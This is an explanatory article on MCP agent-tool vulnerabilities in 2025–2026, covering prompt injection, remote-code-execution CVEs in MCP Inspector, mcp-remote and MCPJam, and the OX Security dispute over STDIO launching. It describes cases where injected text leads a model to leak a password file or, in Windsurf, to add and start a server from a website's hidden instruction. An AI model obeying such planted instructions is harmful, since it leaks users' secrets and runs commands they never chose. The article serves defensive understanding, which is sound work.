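# Security flaws and malicious packages in AI agent tools, 2025 to 2026

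## How agents connect to tools and how their flaws are recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a user's goal by taking actions, such as reading a file, searching a database or sending an email. The model only produces text, so it needs tools to act. Tools are ordinary software that carries out a request and returns a result. Most agent tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard in its field and concludes that its adoption has outpaced its security model.

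As with other software, some agent tools contain mistakes that let an outsider read files or run programs on the user's machine, and others look useful but are published to steal from whoever installs them. The public record of both for 2025 and 2026 is large and uneven, and it is hard to understand without knowing roughly what happens when an agent uses a tool.

### One tool call from start to finish

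The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs MCP clients, each of which connects to exactly one MCP server, the program that offers the tools. An application connected to five servers therefore runs five clients. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only what it needs for its own job and cannot see into the other servers.

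Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The client has already sent the weather server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned its list of tools. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, the list has one entry, with a name (`get_weather`), a one-line description and a schema for the tool's input, which is a city name or zip code. The host adds this entry and the user's question to the text that the model reads. The model picks the tool and writes a call to it with "New York" as the location, and the client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server's code looks up the weather by whatever method its author chose and returns a line of text giving it as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to what the model reads, and the model writes its answer.

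The model never sees the server's code, only the catalogue entry for each tool, and most entries give little detail. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers the entries of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned a security restriction or warned against misuse. The catalogue can also change after the user has approved a server. The NSA notes that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities without a new request for consent.

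The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol cannot enforce this, so the maker of the host application decides whether a confirmation box appears and how much it shows.

### Local servers and remote servers

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard channels, or transports, between client and server. Messages have the same meaning on both, but the security problems differ considerably.

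With the STDIO transport, the client starts the server as a process on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the two exchange messages, one per line, through standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. The server does not have to listen on the network.

To add such a server, the user writes an entry in the host's configuration file. The official Model Context Protocol guide to local servers has one for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. With a single folder, it looks like this:

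```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "/Users/ana/Desktop"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The word `filesystem` is a label, and the rest is a command that Claude Desktop runs when it starts. The command uses `npx`, which fetches a package from the npm registry and executes it. The `-y` option skips the prompt to confirm installation, the long name identifies the package, and the last item is the folder that the server may open. Adding a local tool therefore means naming a program for the computer to run. This entry gives no version number, so `npx` runs whatever the registry has under that name when it fetches the package.

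The server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so it can do anything to files that the user can. Only the server's own code restricts it to the folder in the last line. If that code contains a mistake, or if the package is malicious, the operating system will not enforce the restriction. An entry can also contain secrets. The guide's example for a web search server includes a field for the user's API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another.

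The format does not restrict `command` to real MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses attackers who insert a harmful start-up command into a configuration. It requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command in full and wait for approval. It also recommends, but does not require, that they run servers in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions. The document states that the STDIO transport is not inherently vulnerable, which some security researchers dispute.

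With the HTTP transport, the server runs as an independent process at a web address, and many clients can use it at once. A company can run one server for all its customers, so they don't have to install anything. The server has its operator's permissions plus whatever access each user has granted, which can be broad. According to the NSA, users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, give its tools blanket permission to act, which may cover all their repositories, including private ones.

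Anyone who can send a request to an HTTP server can try to use it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, teaching material from a maker of security testing software, classes these servers as web APIs that have the same weaknesses as any other and can be used by clients without AI. An attacker may therefore not need to fool a model. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a request. This check guards against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's site and then to the victim's own machine. A web page in the victim's browser can then send commands to a server running on that machine. The specification recommends, but does not require, authentication and that a server meant for one machine listen only on that machine. According to the NSA, many implementations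 have no authentication at all. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions from this transport but kept the Origin check as a requirement and the other two rules as recommendations.

### Prompt injection

A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the model will read, so that the model will follow them.

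The user from before has now connected both the weather server and the filesystem server. The weather server returns "72°F, partly cloudy", followed by a sentence that tells the assistant to open a file of passwords on the desktop and copy its contents into the location field of the next weather request. The model may ignore this instruction, but if it obeys, it reads the file through the filesystem server and then calls `get_weather` with the passwords in place of the city. Whoever runs the weather server then has the passwords. The two servers never communicate directly, but this does not prevent the leak, because the model reads the output of both.

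An attacker can do this without owning a server by putting the same instruction in a web page or email that a tool fetches. Security researchers call this variant indirect prompt injection. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers wrote that the risk comes from the whole set of tools a user has combined in a session, not from any single server. One injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, wherever its tools came from, though MCP makes dangerous combinations of tools easier to assemble.

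Prompt injection can also let an attacker exploit an ordinary software flaw. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into plain formatted text. Its tool checked only that the web address was not empty. A manipulated prompt could lead the model to request a page at an internal address, which the server could reach but the attacker could not, and the tool would fetch it. This flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A contributor later added a filter for private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that it had the known loopholes of the project it came from, so a recorded fix may leave part of the flaw in place.

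### From private report to public record

The Markdownify flaw has the number CVE-2025-5276. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue in which each record covers one software vulnerability.

Usually, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the maintainer, often with a proof of concept, which is code that exploits the flaw. The maintainer then releases a fixed version and publishes an advisory listing the vulnerable versions. During this process, the flaw gets a CVE number from a numbering authority. These authorities are organisations that volunteer for the role, including software vendors, open-source projects, bug bounty services and research groups, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An authority can reserve a number first and publish the record later, once it has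 a description and at least one public reference.

Many flaws never get a CVE number. Shi and colleagues identified 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers from entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's more detailed copy of the CVE catalogue. They then found 18 more by reading the issue pages of the 100 projects they had collected.

Most records also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. The score reflects how much damage an attacker could do and how hard the attack would be, not how likely anyone is to try it. The US standards institute NIST, which runs the NVD, used to add its own details to the records routinely. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST limited this work to the highest-risk flaws, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich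 only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). It also stopped routinely giving a second score where the numbering authority had already given one, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The only score on a recent MCP flaw may therefore come from the software's vendor or the firm that found the flaw, neither of which is neutral.

A few flaws later appear on a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. CISA adds a flaw to its list if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and users have a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, and so does running malicious code against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attacks. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own KEV list.

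CISA adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities only if the flaw has a CVE number and a remedy. A flaw's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that attackers haven't exploited it.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

Press coverage of agent security often merges four claims: that a flaw exists, that a researcher has demonstrated an attack on their own system or with the owner's consent, that attackers have used the flaw against systems they do not own, and that victims lost data, money, or control of a machine. A critical CVSS score supports only the claim that a flaw exists. A KEV entry supports the claim that attackers have used the flaw, but does not show whether victims lost anything.

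Official documents can also lead a hurried reader to mistake demonstrations and flaws for incidents. The NSA's paper lists MCP risks that have been "identified and/or exploited in the real world". One item is a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious MCP server to extract WhatsApp messages. Another is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, for which the paper gives a CVE number and a fixed version but reports no attack.

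The evidence for such claims comes from several kinds of source, each biased in some way. Researchers' disclosures give the most technical detail, but researchers choose their own targets, and many work for companies that sell protection against what they find. Operators of hosted services can see what happened in their own logs, but they have legal and commercial reasons to publish as little as possible. Captured malware shows that somebody meant harm, but the sample contains only the packages that defenders caught. Exploitation lists depend on where defenders have placed their sensors, and they tend to miss malicious packages because they rely on CVE numbers, which those packages seldom have. Scans count servers that respond or code that matches a pattern, so they miss private networks and include test machines and false positives.

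The number of flaws recorded in databases goes up when more people look for them, whether or not the software has got worse, and counts depend heavily on how researchers sort the records. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE catalogue through February 2026, retrieved 119 records and kept 24. Most of the discarded records concerned something else with the same initials, such as chip packaging or Linux kernel drivers. Of the 24 flaws, 11 were in MCP servers. Shi and colleagues searched the NVD for "MCP" as of the same month, retrieved 116 records, and counted 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers alone, about three times as many from nearly the same material. The dates are also unreliable. Fourteen of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues kept are listed under January 2025, largely because many records give only a year and the team's software filled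 in the first of January.

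## Code execution flaws in developer tools and connection libraries

In June and July 2025, security researchers disclosed two critical flaws in programs that developers use to test and connect MCP servers. One was in MCP Inspector, the official testing tool that the NSA's paper mentions. The other was in mcp-remote, an adapter that lets host applications without HTTP support reach servers over a network. Both flaws allowed remote code execution, so an attacker could run programs of their choice on someone else's machine without having to fool a language model.

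### The proxy in MCP Inspector

A developer who has just written an MCP server usually wants to call its tools by hand before connecting it to an AI application. MCP Inspector provides a web page for this. A web page cannot start programs on the computer that displays it, so Inspector also has a proxy, a program that runs on the same machine and listens on network port 6277. The developer types the command that starts their server, and the page sends the command to the proxy, which runs it and relays messages between the page and the server.

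The proxy was therefore meant to run commands, but a flaw, CVE-2025-49596, let anybody send them. Researchers at the security company Tenable, who were the first to report the flaw, watched the traffic between the page and the proxy and saw that the page sent no password or other credential. They sent the proxy a command to wait for ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. Inspector had more than 38,000 downloads a week, by Tenable's figures. Some developers ran it without choosing to, because the `mcp dev` command in the official Python quickstart guide starts Inspector by default, as Lumelsky (2025) points out in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*.

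Vulnerable versions also listened on every network interface, so any computer on the same office network could send the proxy a command directly. If the developer had started Inspector on a publicly reachable server, anyone on the internet could do the same. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* counts 560 Inspector instances on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Their versions were unknown, so some may already have had the fix. The count also misses laptops behind a router or firewall, which were still exposed through their owners' web browsing.

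### How a web page reaches a local program

A firewall that blocks connections from outside a network doesn't stop requests from a browser inside it. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site or device, which accepts it as the visitor's own. In the standard example, from MDN's *Local network access*, a page changes the settings of the visitor's home router so that the attacker can redirect the household to fake websites.

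A browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading replies from another unless the other site permits it. In many cases the browser still sends the request and only withholds the reply. *0.0.0.0 Day* (Lumelsky, 2024) traces complaints about this to a 2006 Firefox bug report. An attacker targeting Inspector hardly needs the reply, because the harm is done once the proxy has started the program. Before sending some requests to another site, browsers also check whether that site accepts them, but the vulnerable proxy replied that it accepted requests from every website.

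The attack works when a developer opens a malicious web page, perhaps a blog post about MCP, while Inspector is running. A script on the page makes the browser send a request containing a command to port 6277 on the developer's machine, and Inspector's proxy runs the command with the developer's permissions.

A script usually addresses the visitor's machine as 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or the loopback address. Chrome had begun to restrict public websites' access to this address, but Lumelsky found that the restriction left out 0.0.0.0. IANA's official registry, *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space*, defines 0.0.0.0 as "this host on this network" and does not allow it as a destination. macOS and Linux deliver requests for it to the local machine anyway, though Windows does not. In Lumelsky's test, a page on a public domain sent a request to 0.0.0.0 that reached a server listening only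 on 127.0.0.1.

Lumelsky's employer, the security company Oligo, reported the browser bug to the browser makers in April 2024. Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed to block 0.0.0.0 completely by version 133, and the engineer in charge said that the address was little used and that almost all of its use seemed to be malware. Apple blocked it in test versions of its next operating systems, while Firefox had no immediate fix. In June 2025 Lumelsky still described the bug as unpatched in Chromium and Firefox, and used 0.0.0.0 to attack Inspector. The Inspector flaw did not depend on the browser bug, since Tenable's version of the attack used the ordinary address, 127.0.0.1.

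DNS rebinding, the attack that MCP's Origin header rule guards against, defeats the same-origin policy. The owner of a domain controls its record in DNS, the directory that turns domain names into numerical addresses. Once the victim has opened a page on the attacker's domain, the attacker changes the record to the address of the victim's own machine. When a script on the page reconnects to the domain, the browser sends the request to the Inspector proxy. Because the browser identifies sites by name rather than numerical address, it treats the proxy as part of the attacker's site and also lets the script read the replies. According to Tenable, whether the attack succeeds depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

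After DNS rebinding, the browser treats the attacker's page and the proxy as the same website, so Anthropic could not fix Inspector just by making the proxy stop allowing requests from other websites.

Browser makers have since added a more general defence. Under WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft web standard, a browser must ask the user before a public website can contact the user's machine or local network. The draft classes 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address and requires a check on every new connection to guard against rebinding. According to *Intent to Extend Experiment* from Chromestatus, Google's tracker of Chrome features, Chrome introduced the permission prompt in version 142. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in desktop versions 151 to 153, and CyberInsider reports that version 153 has the protection on by default. Gower's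 *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (2026) shows that preparatory work on WebKit, Safari's engine, was still under way in July 2026. According to the draft, local services must still defend themselves against forged requests, and a user can always click "allow".

### The fix in version 0.14.1

Since version 0.14.1, Inspector has generated a random session token each time it starts. It prints the token in the developer's terminal and offers a link to its own page with the token already filled in. The page adds the token to each request, and the proxy rejects any request without it. An attacker's page can still make the browser send a request, but it cannot learn the token because it cannot read the terminal or the address of the Inspector page. The browser also does not add the token automatically, as it might a login cookie. Rebinding lets the attacker's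 script reach the proxy, but the script still lacks the token.

The proxy also checks the Origin header, which a script cannot change, and rejects requests from any site other than its own local page. According to Lumelsky, it checks the Host header as well, which contains the name the browser looked up and so still shows the attacker's domain after rebinding.

Either defence alone would stop the web page attack, but each covers a gap in the other. Only the token can stop a program outside the browser that forges an Origin header. Developers who switch the token off, using a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY", depend on the origin check. The new version also listens only on localhost, so other computers on the network cannot connect to it.

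The timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* begins on 6 March 2025, when Tenable asked Anthropic for a security contact. Anthropic wanted the report to go through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, but HackerOne's rules conflicted with Tenable's, and the two companies spent almost three weeks on this. Tenable sent the details on 26 March. Oligo reported the same flaw on 18 April and learned that another researcher had already reported it. On 6 June Tenable alerted Anthropic to public material about the flaw, and on 13 June, 79 days after the first full report, Anthropic confirmed the fix. Lumelsky calls this prompt, but it seems slow for a missing login check on a program that runs commands.

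The public record appeared the same day with a severity score of 9.4, according to *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025), credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Tenable later complained that some coverage left out its role in the discovery. The Tenable and Oligo reports cover the same flaw, though a reader counting articles could easily think there were two.

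### The login address in mcp-remote

Host applications such as Claude Desktop could at first connect only to local servers, over the STDIO transport. To reach a remote server, the host starts the mcp-remote package as it would any local server, and the package forwards messages to the remote server over HTTP. The configuration entry has the same form as the filesystem example, with `mcp-remote` as the package and the remote server's web address in place of the folder. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) cites instructions from Cloudflare and Hugging Face that use mcp-remote.

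Many remote servers require the user to log in. MCP uses OAuth for this, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons. The user logs in on a web page, and the application receives a token instead of the password. The client needs to know where the login page is, so it asks the server. If the server is malicious, the attacker chooses the answer. JFrog traced that answer through the code:

1. The host starts mcp-remote, which contacts the server. The server refuses the request with the code 401, which tells the client to log in first.
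2. mcp-remote asks for the server's login details. The reply has a field called `authorization_endpoint`, which should contain the address of the login page. The malicious server puts a specially written text there.
3. mcp-remote registers itself with the server, and the server accepts.
4. The official MCP library for TypeScript turns the text into a URL and adds some parameters to the end. Text that does not have the form of a URL would fail here, but the library did not check that the URL led to a web page.
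5. mcp-remote hands the URL to `open`, a popular npm package that opens files and addresses in whatever program the operating system has assigned to them.
6. `open` has the operating system open the URL, and the attacker's program or command runs.

All of this happens while mcp-remote is connecting, before the model has called a tool or read anything from the server.

The attacker's options in the last step depend on the operating system. A URL's scheme, such as `https`, determines how the system handles it. The `file` scheme points to a file on disk, and opening the URL can run that file if it is a program. This works on Windows, macOS and Linux, but is of limited use because the attacker can start the calculator but cannot pass instructions to a more powerful program. JFrog also tried a program on a network share, and Windows displayed a security warning.

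On Windows, `open` puts the URL inside double quotation marks in a command for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. PowerShell evaluates any expression inside double quotation marks before it runs the command, so an expression hidden in the URL runs as code. This is command injection, a flaw by which input meant as data runs as an operating system command. The package encodes the finished command, but this does not prevent the attack, because PowerShell decodes it. The conversion to a URL also replaces spaces with a code, and most useful commands contain spaces. JFrog's researchers found a form of URL that the conversion leaves unchanged and used it to run a complete command that wrote a file to the disk.

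On macOS and Linux, `open` passes the URL as a single argument directly to the system's own opening program. No shell interprets the URL, so expressions inside it are not executed. The attacker can still start programs through the `file` scheme but has little control over their arguments. JFrog thought that attackers might be able to run full commands on these systems, given more research, but did not demonstrate this.

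Users are at risk if they connect to a server that an attacker owns or has taken over. If the connection is unencrypted, an attacker on the same local network can also change a genuine server's reply. JFrog considers this likely inside companies, where people trust internal servers, but gives no figures on how many connect that way.

The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. The official CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), gives it a severity score of 9.6. JFrog, a CVE numbering authority, scored its own finding, but the details support a high rating, at least for Windows.

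### The same mistake in other clients

mcp-remote was one of many clients that opened the server's login address without checking it properly. Between June and August 2025, two other security companies found the same weakness in a series of better-known products. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* covers the code editors VS Code and Windsurf, the chat program Cherry Studio and several web applications. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes attacks on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI used the same `open` package as mcp-remote. The package's documentation warns that it makes no security guarantees and that developers must clean untrusted input themselves.

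Obsidian Security's main advice is to accept only `http` and `https` addresses, but Claude Code already did this and was still vulnerable on Windows. It passed the address to the older Windows command shell, where Veria Labs could attach a second command to a valid web address. The next version used PowerShell and had much the same problem as mcp-remote. Anthropic then removed the shell. A client therefore needs to check the address's scheme and avoid passing the address to any shell.

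In clients that run inside a browser, the danger comes from addresses that use the `javascript` scheme. Opening one runs the code it contains, in some cases with access to the page that opened it. ChatGPT also passed on the server's address, but its site's strict policy on which scripts may run blocked the attack. The attack worked on MCP Inspector, where a malicious server could run a script in Inspector's own page that read the session token and used it to send the proxy a command. The defences from version 0.14.1 did not stop this, because the request came from Inspector's own page with a valid token.

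Veria Labs reported this on 23 June 2025, ten days after Anthropic confirmed the earlier fix. OSV's *GHSA-g9hg-qhmf-q45m* (2025) lists it as a separate flaw, CVE-2025-58444, with a score of 8.6 and a fix in version 0.16.6. Anthropic also changed the official TypeScript library to reject dangerous schemes, which protects other clients built on it once they update.

### MCPJam Inspector

The same flaw appeared in January 2026 in MCPJam Inspector, a separate tool for developing and testing MCP servers. OSV's *REC in MCPJam inspector due to HTTP Endpoint exposes* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-23744. The tool has an HTTP endpoint that accepts requests to connect to a server. Each request contains a command and its arguments, which the tool ran without checking who sent them. Version 1.4.3 fixed this, seven months after Anthropic fixed the same flaw in its own Inspector.

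MCPJam Inspector also listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, which means it accepted connections through all of the machine's network interfaces. Another computer could therefore send the command directly, without anyone opening a web page. This use of 0.0.0.0 is unrelated to the browser bug.

For this reason the advisory calls the flaw similar to CVE-2025-49596 but more severe. The comparison is unfair to MCPJam inspector, because Tenable had shown that old versions of MCP Inspector also listened on all interfaces and were open to the same direct attack. The severity scores are not directly comparable either. MITRE's *REC in MCPJam inspector due to HTTP Endpoint exposes* (2026) gives 9.8 on version 3.1 of the CVSS scale, while the 9.4 for MCP Inspector is on version 4.0. For both tools, a "remote" attacker often has to be on the same network, unless the machine is reachable from the internet.

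### Proof of attack and evidence of harm

The researchers showed that the attacks work by making the vulnerable programs wait, open a calculator or write a file, which are harmless substitutes for what an attacker might do. JFrog tested its attack on real software on a test machine, not on a real victim, and describes the result as the first full remote code execution of its kind "in a real-world scenario".

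None of these disclosures identifies anyone who was attacked. CISA adds a note to many CVE records on whether exploitation is known. The note for mcp-remote is "none", and the one for MCPJam Inspector is "poc", meaning that only a proof of concept is known. MITRE's time stamps show that CISA added these notes 24 and 10 minutes, respectively, after the records were published, which is too early to rule out later attacks.

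## The dispute over starting local servers by command

MCP Inspector and MCPJam Inspector could start an MCP server from a command, and both accepted that command from strangers. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published by the application security company OX Security on 15 April 2026, traces flaws like these to a single cause, "an architectural design decision baked into Anthropic's official MCP SDKs". Developers use these SDKs, which are libraries, to add MCP to their applications. Anthropic replied that the libraries work as intended.

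The research began in November 2025 with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add a local MCP server by typing a command and its arguments. According to the team's account in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the machine hosting the agent ran any operating system command entered this way. If the command did not start an MCP server, an error message appeared, but only after the command had run. The team first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, then traced the call to the official MCP library.

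That library starts a local server from two values, `command` and `args`. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* contrasts two ways of filling them in, shortened here:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
StdioServerParameters(command=user_input_command, args=user_input_arguments)
```

The developer hard-codes the command in the first line, but in the second the application's user supplies it, and the library runs it with the application's permissions. OX Security itself calls the second line "bad practice", but complains that the library neither prevents this nor warns developers about it.

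### The attacks and the products

OX Security made more than 30 reports to the makers of MCP software. Many concerned web applications with a settings page for adding MCP servers. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, gives a session token to anyone who requests one. With the token, a stranger can add a "server" with any command they like. LangFlow is meant for local use, but the researchers found 915 copies on the public internet. They reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

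Two other products, Flowise and Upsonic, had tried to prevent this by accepting only certain commands, such as `python`, `npm` and `npx`. But `npx` has an option that makes it run any command it receives as an argument, so the researchers passed their own command that way.

Letta and DocsGPT, both platforms for building agents, offered only remote servers on their settings pages, but the code behind the pages still accepted STDIO. On Letta's live service, the researchers intercepted the page's request, changed the transport to STDIO and added a command, which Letta's machine ran.

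In the code editor Windsurf, the command can come from the model. The victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from an attacker's website. When Windsurf contacts the site, it receives different content with a hidden instruction, adds a server to its own MCP configuration file and starts that server immediately. OX Security calls this "zero-click", but the term is accurate only in that Windsurf never asks for approval, since the victim still has to visit the site and copy the prompt. Other coding assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code, ask at least once before changing the file.

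OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives these CVE numbers:

| Who could set the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Anyone who could reach the application | LangFlow (no number), GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
| Anyone with an account | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), where anyone can register |
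| Anyone who could add a server or task, by way of a permitted program | Flowise (CVE-2026-40933), Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625) |
| Anyone who altered the request that the settings page sent | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta (no number) |
| A website, through the model | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |

The company's main statement gives Jaaz the same number as Bisheng, apparently by mistake. Attackers have since targeted an endpoint of this kind in LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. The advisory also lists five flaws that other researchers had reported and that OX Security attributes to the same cause, including CVE-2026-22252 in the chat application LibreChat and the MCP Inspector flaw.

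Some makers responded quickly. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw that Anthropic calls a feature* lists fixes for LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng by 1 May 2026, but no confirmed fixes for Windsurf or Langchain-Chatchat. Upsonic added a warning.

The headline figures are much weaker evidence than the product findings. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post by a blogger who promotes a rival tool, gives 73 million downloads for the official Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another MCP library. These total roughly the 150 million in OX Security's title, but FastMCP depends on the official library, so one installation can count as two downloads. The team extrapolated the figure of 200,000 servers from about 7,000 that it found on public addresses. Finding a server this way doesn't show that a stranger can set its commands,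 since the operator may require a login. The team has much better evidence from running commands on six live services with paying customers.

### The registry test

The researchers also submitted a harmless proof of concept, posing as a malicious MCP server, to 11 registries. Nine published it without a security review, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory, according to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. GitHub rejected it, and the registry for the coding assistant Cline did not respond. The main statement lists registries as one of four families of attack, while the advisory's fourth family is the altered requests to Letta and DocsGPT.

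The result is bad for the registries, but it has little to do with how the library starts a server. A malicious server's configuration entry could look just like the filesystem server's, with `npx` and a package name, so checking the command would not catch it. A published listing also doesn't show that anyone would have installed the server. OX Security wants registries to require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity the registry has verified. This would make publishers easier to trace, but somebody would still have to inspect the code.

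### Anthropic's reply

Most of what is public about Anthropic's reply comes through OX Security, which contacted the company on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, which quotes the full report, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how these servers work and said, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat attributes only the word "expected" directly to Anthropic. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

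ITPro quotes a different reply, in which Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That makes sense for a coding assistant that requires approval before editing its configuration, but it does not address the complaint about the libraries, which do not require permission.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the library does not protect a client and a local server from each other, because "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who wants to isolate the server must do so themselves. This passage does not address who may choose the command that starts the server.

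Anthropic's spokesperson Jennifer Martinez came closer to addressing that question when responding to a different report. She said that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the system's existing protections, according to remarks reproduced on longform.social. LangChain was more explicit and told OX Security that checking untrusted input is "the responsibility of the application author".

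Nine days after OX Security's first message, Anthropic updated its security file to advise caution with STDIO adapters. The researchers said "this change didn't fix anything".

### Whether the launcher is at fault

Nobody disputes that the library runs whatever command it receives. Cantina, a security company, quotes the Python library's description of the `command` field: "The executable to run to start the server." OX Security emphasizes that the command runs even if no server starts. This is hard to avoid, because a client can find out whether an unfamiliar program is an MCP server only by starting it and waiting for an answer.

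Libraries commonly run commands. Python's standard `subprocess` module, for example, starts other programs. If an application passes untrusted text to it, the vulnerability is in the application, not the module. Running a command is a vulnerability when it lets the person who chose the command do something they couldn't already do.

Suppose Ana adds a server to Claude Desktop's configuration file on her laptop, with the command `python` and the argument `weather.py`. Claude Desktop starts the program with her permissions. She could have started it from a terminal herself, so the file gives her no new power. If she enters a command that deletes her documents, she has made a mistake, but nobody has attacked her. An attacker would first need a way to change the file, perhaps by persuading her to paste in an entry.

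Now suppose a company runs a website for building agents and puts the same two fields on its settings page. A stranger opens an account and enters a command that reads the service's stored API keys. The library runs the command as it did for Ana, but on the company's machine and with the service's permissions. Because the stranger had no right to run programs there, this is remote code execution, and the company has to fix it. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* explains that STDIO assumes one trusted caller, while a website with open registration has many callers it cannot trust.

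Letting users run commands is a smaller problem on a hosted service whose purpose is to run customers' code. Several vendors rejected OX Security's reports, saying that commands ran in a sandbox, away from other users' data. OX Security agreed that this protects the data but pointed out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. That would harm the operator, but it is a much smaller problem than a stranger reading every customer's files.

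Windsurf is the hardest case for Anthropic's side because the model wrote a command from a website into the configuration file. The file is on the user's own machine, where the user is entitled to run anything, but the user didn't choose this command. VentureBeat describes the argument for the present design as a rule that anyone who can write to the configuration is authorised to run commands, but that rule fails once a model can edit the file after reading a stranger's text.

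OX Security's claim of a single cause is therefore only partly right. The attacks end with the same step, but different mistakes by the developers led to it. LangFlow gave tokens to strangers, Letta's server accepted a transport that its page did not offer, and Windsurf let the model change the configuration without asking the user. After Anthropic's fix, MCP Inspector still runs whatever command its owner sends, as it should.

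The better argument for OX Security is that so many teams made the mistake. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent projects "stops being a developer mistake". If a dozen teams misuse a function in much the same way, its makers should at least make the danger harder to miss. But it is unclear how common the mistake is, because a list of vulnerable products doesn't show how many teams used the library safely.

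### What a change to the libraries could have prevented

OX Security describes its remedy as a protocol-level change that would instantly protect every dependent project. But each client contains the code that starts the server, usually in a library, so a new library version would protect an application only after its developers adopted it. Clients with their own launch code would need a separate fix. Anthropic had also donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so it no longer formally controlled the standard.

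CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) describes one proposal, that the libraries block high-risk programs by default, including `bash`, `powershell`, `curl` and `rm`. This would stop the crudest attacks, but many local servers need `npx` or `python`, and either can run almost anything. OX Security demonstrated this when it got past Flowise's filter. Even without the option it used, an attacker could have `npx` fetch a package they had published. According to VentureBeat, the strongest technical objection to filtering is that it would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down.

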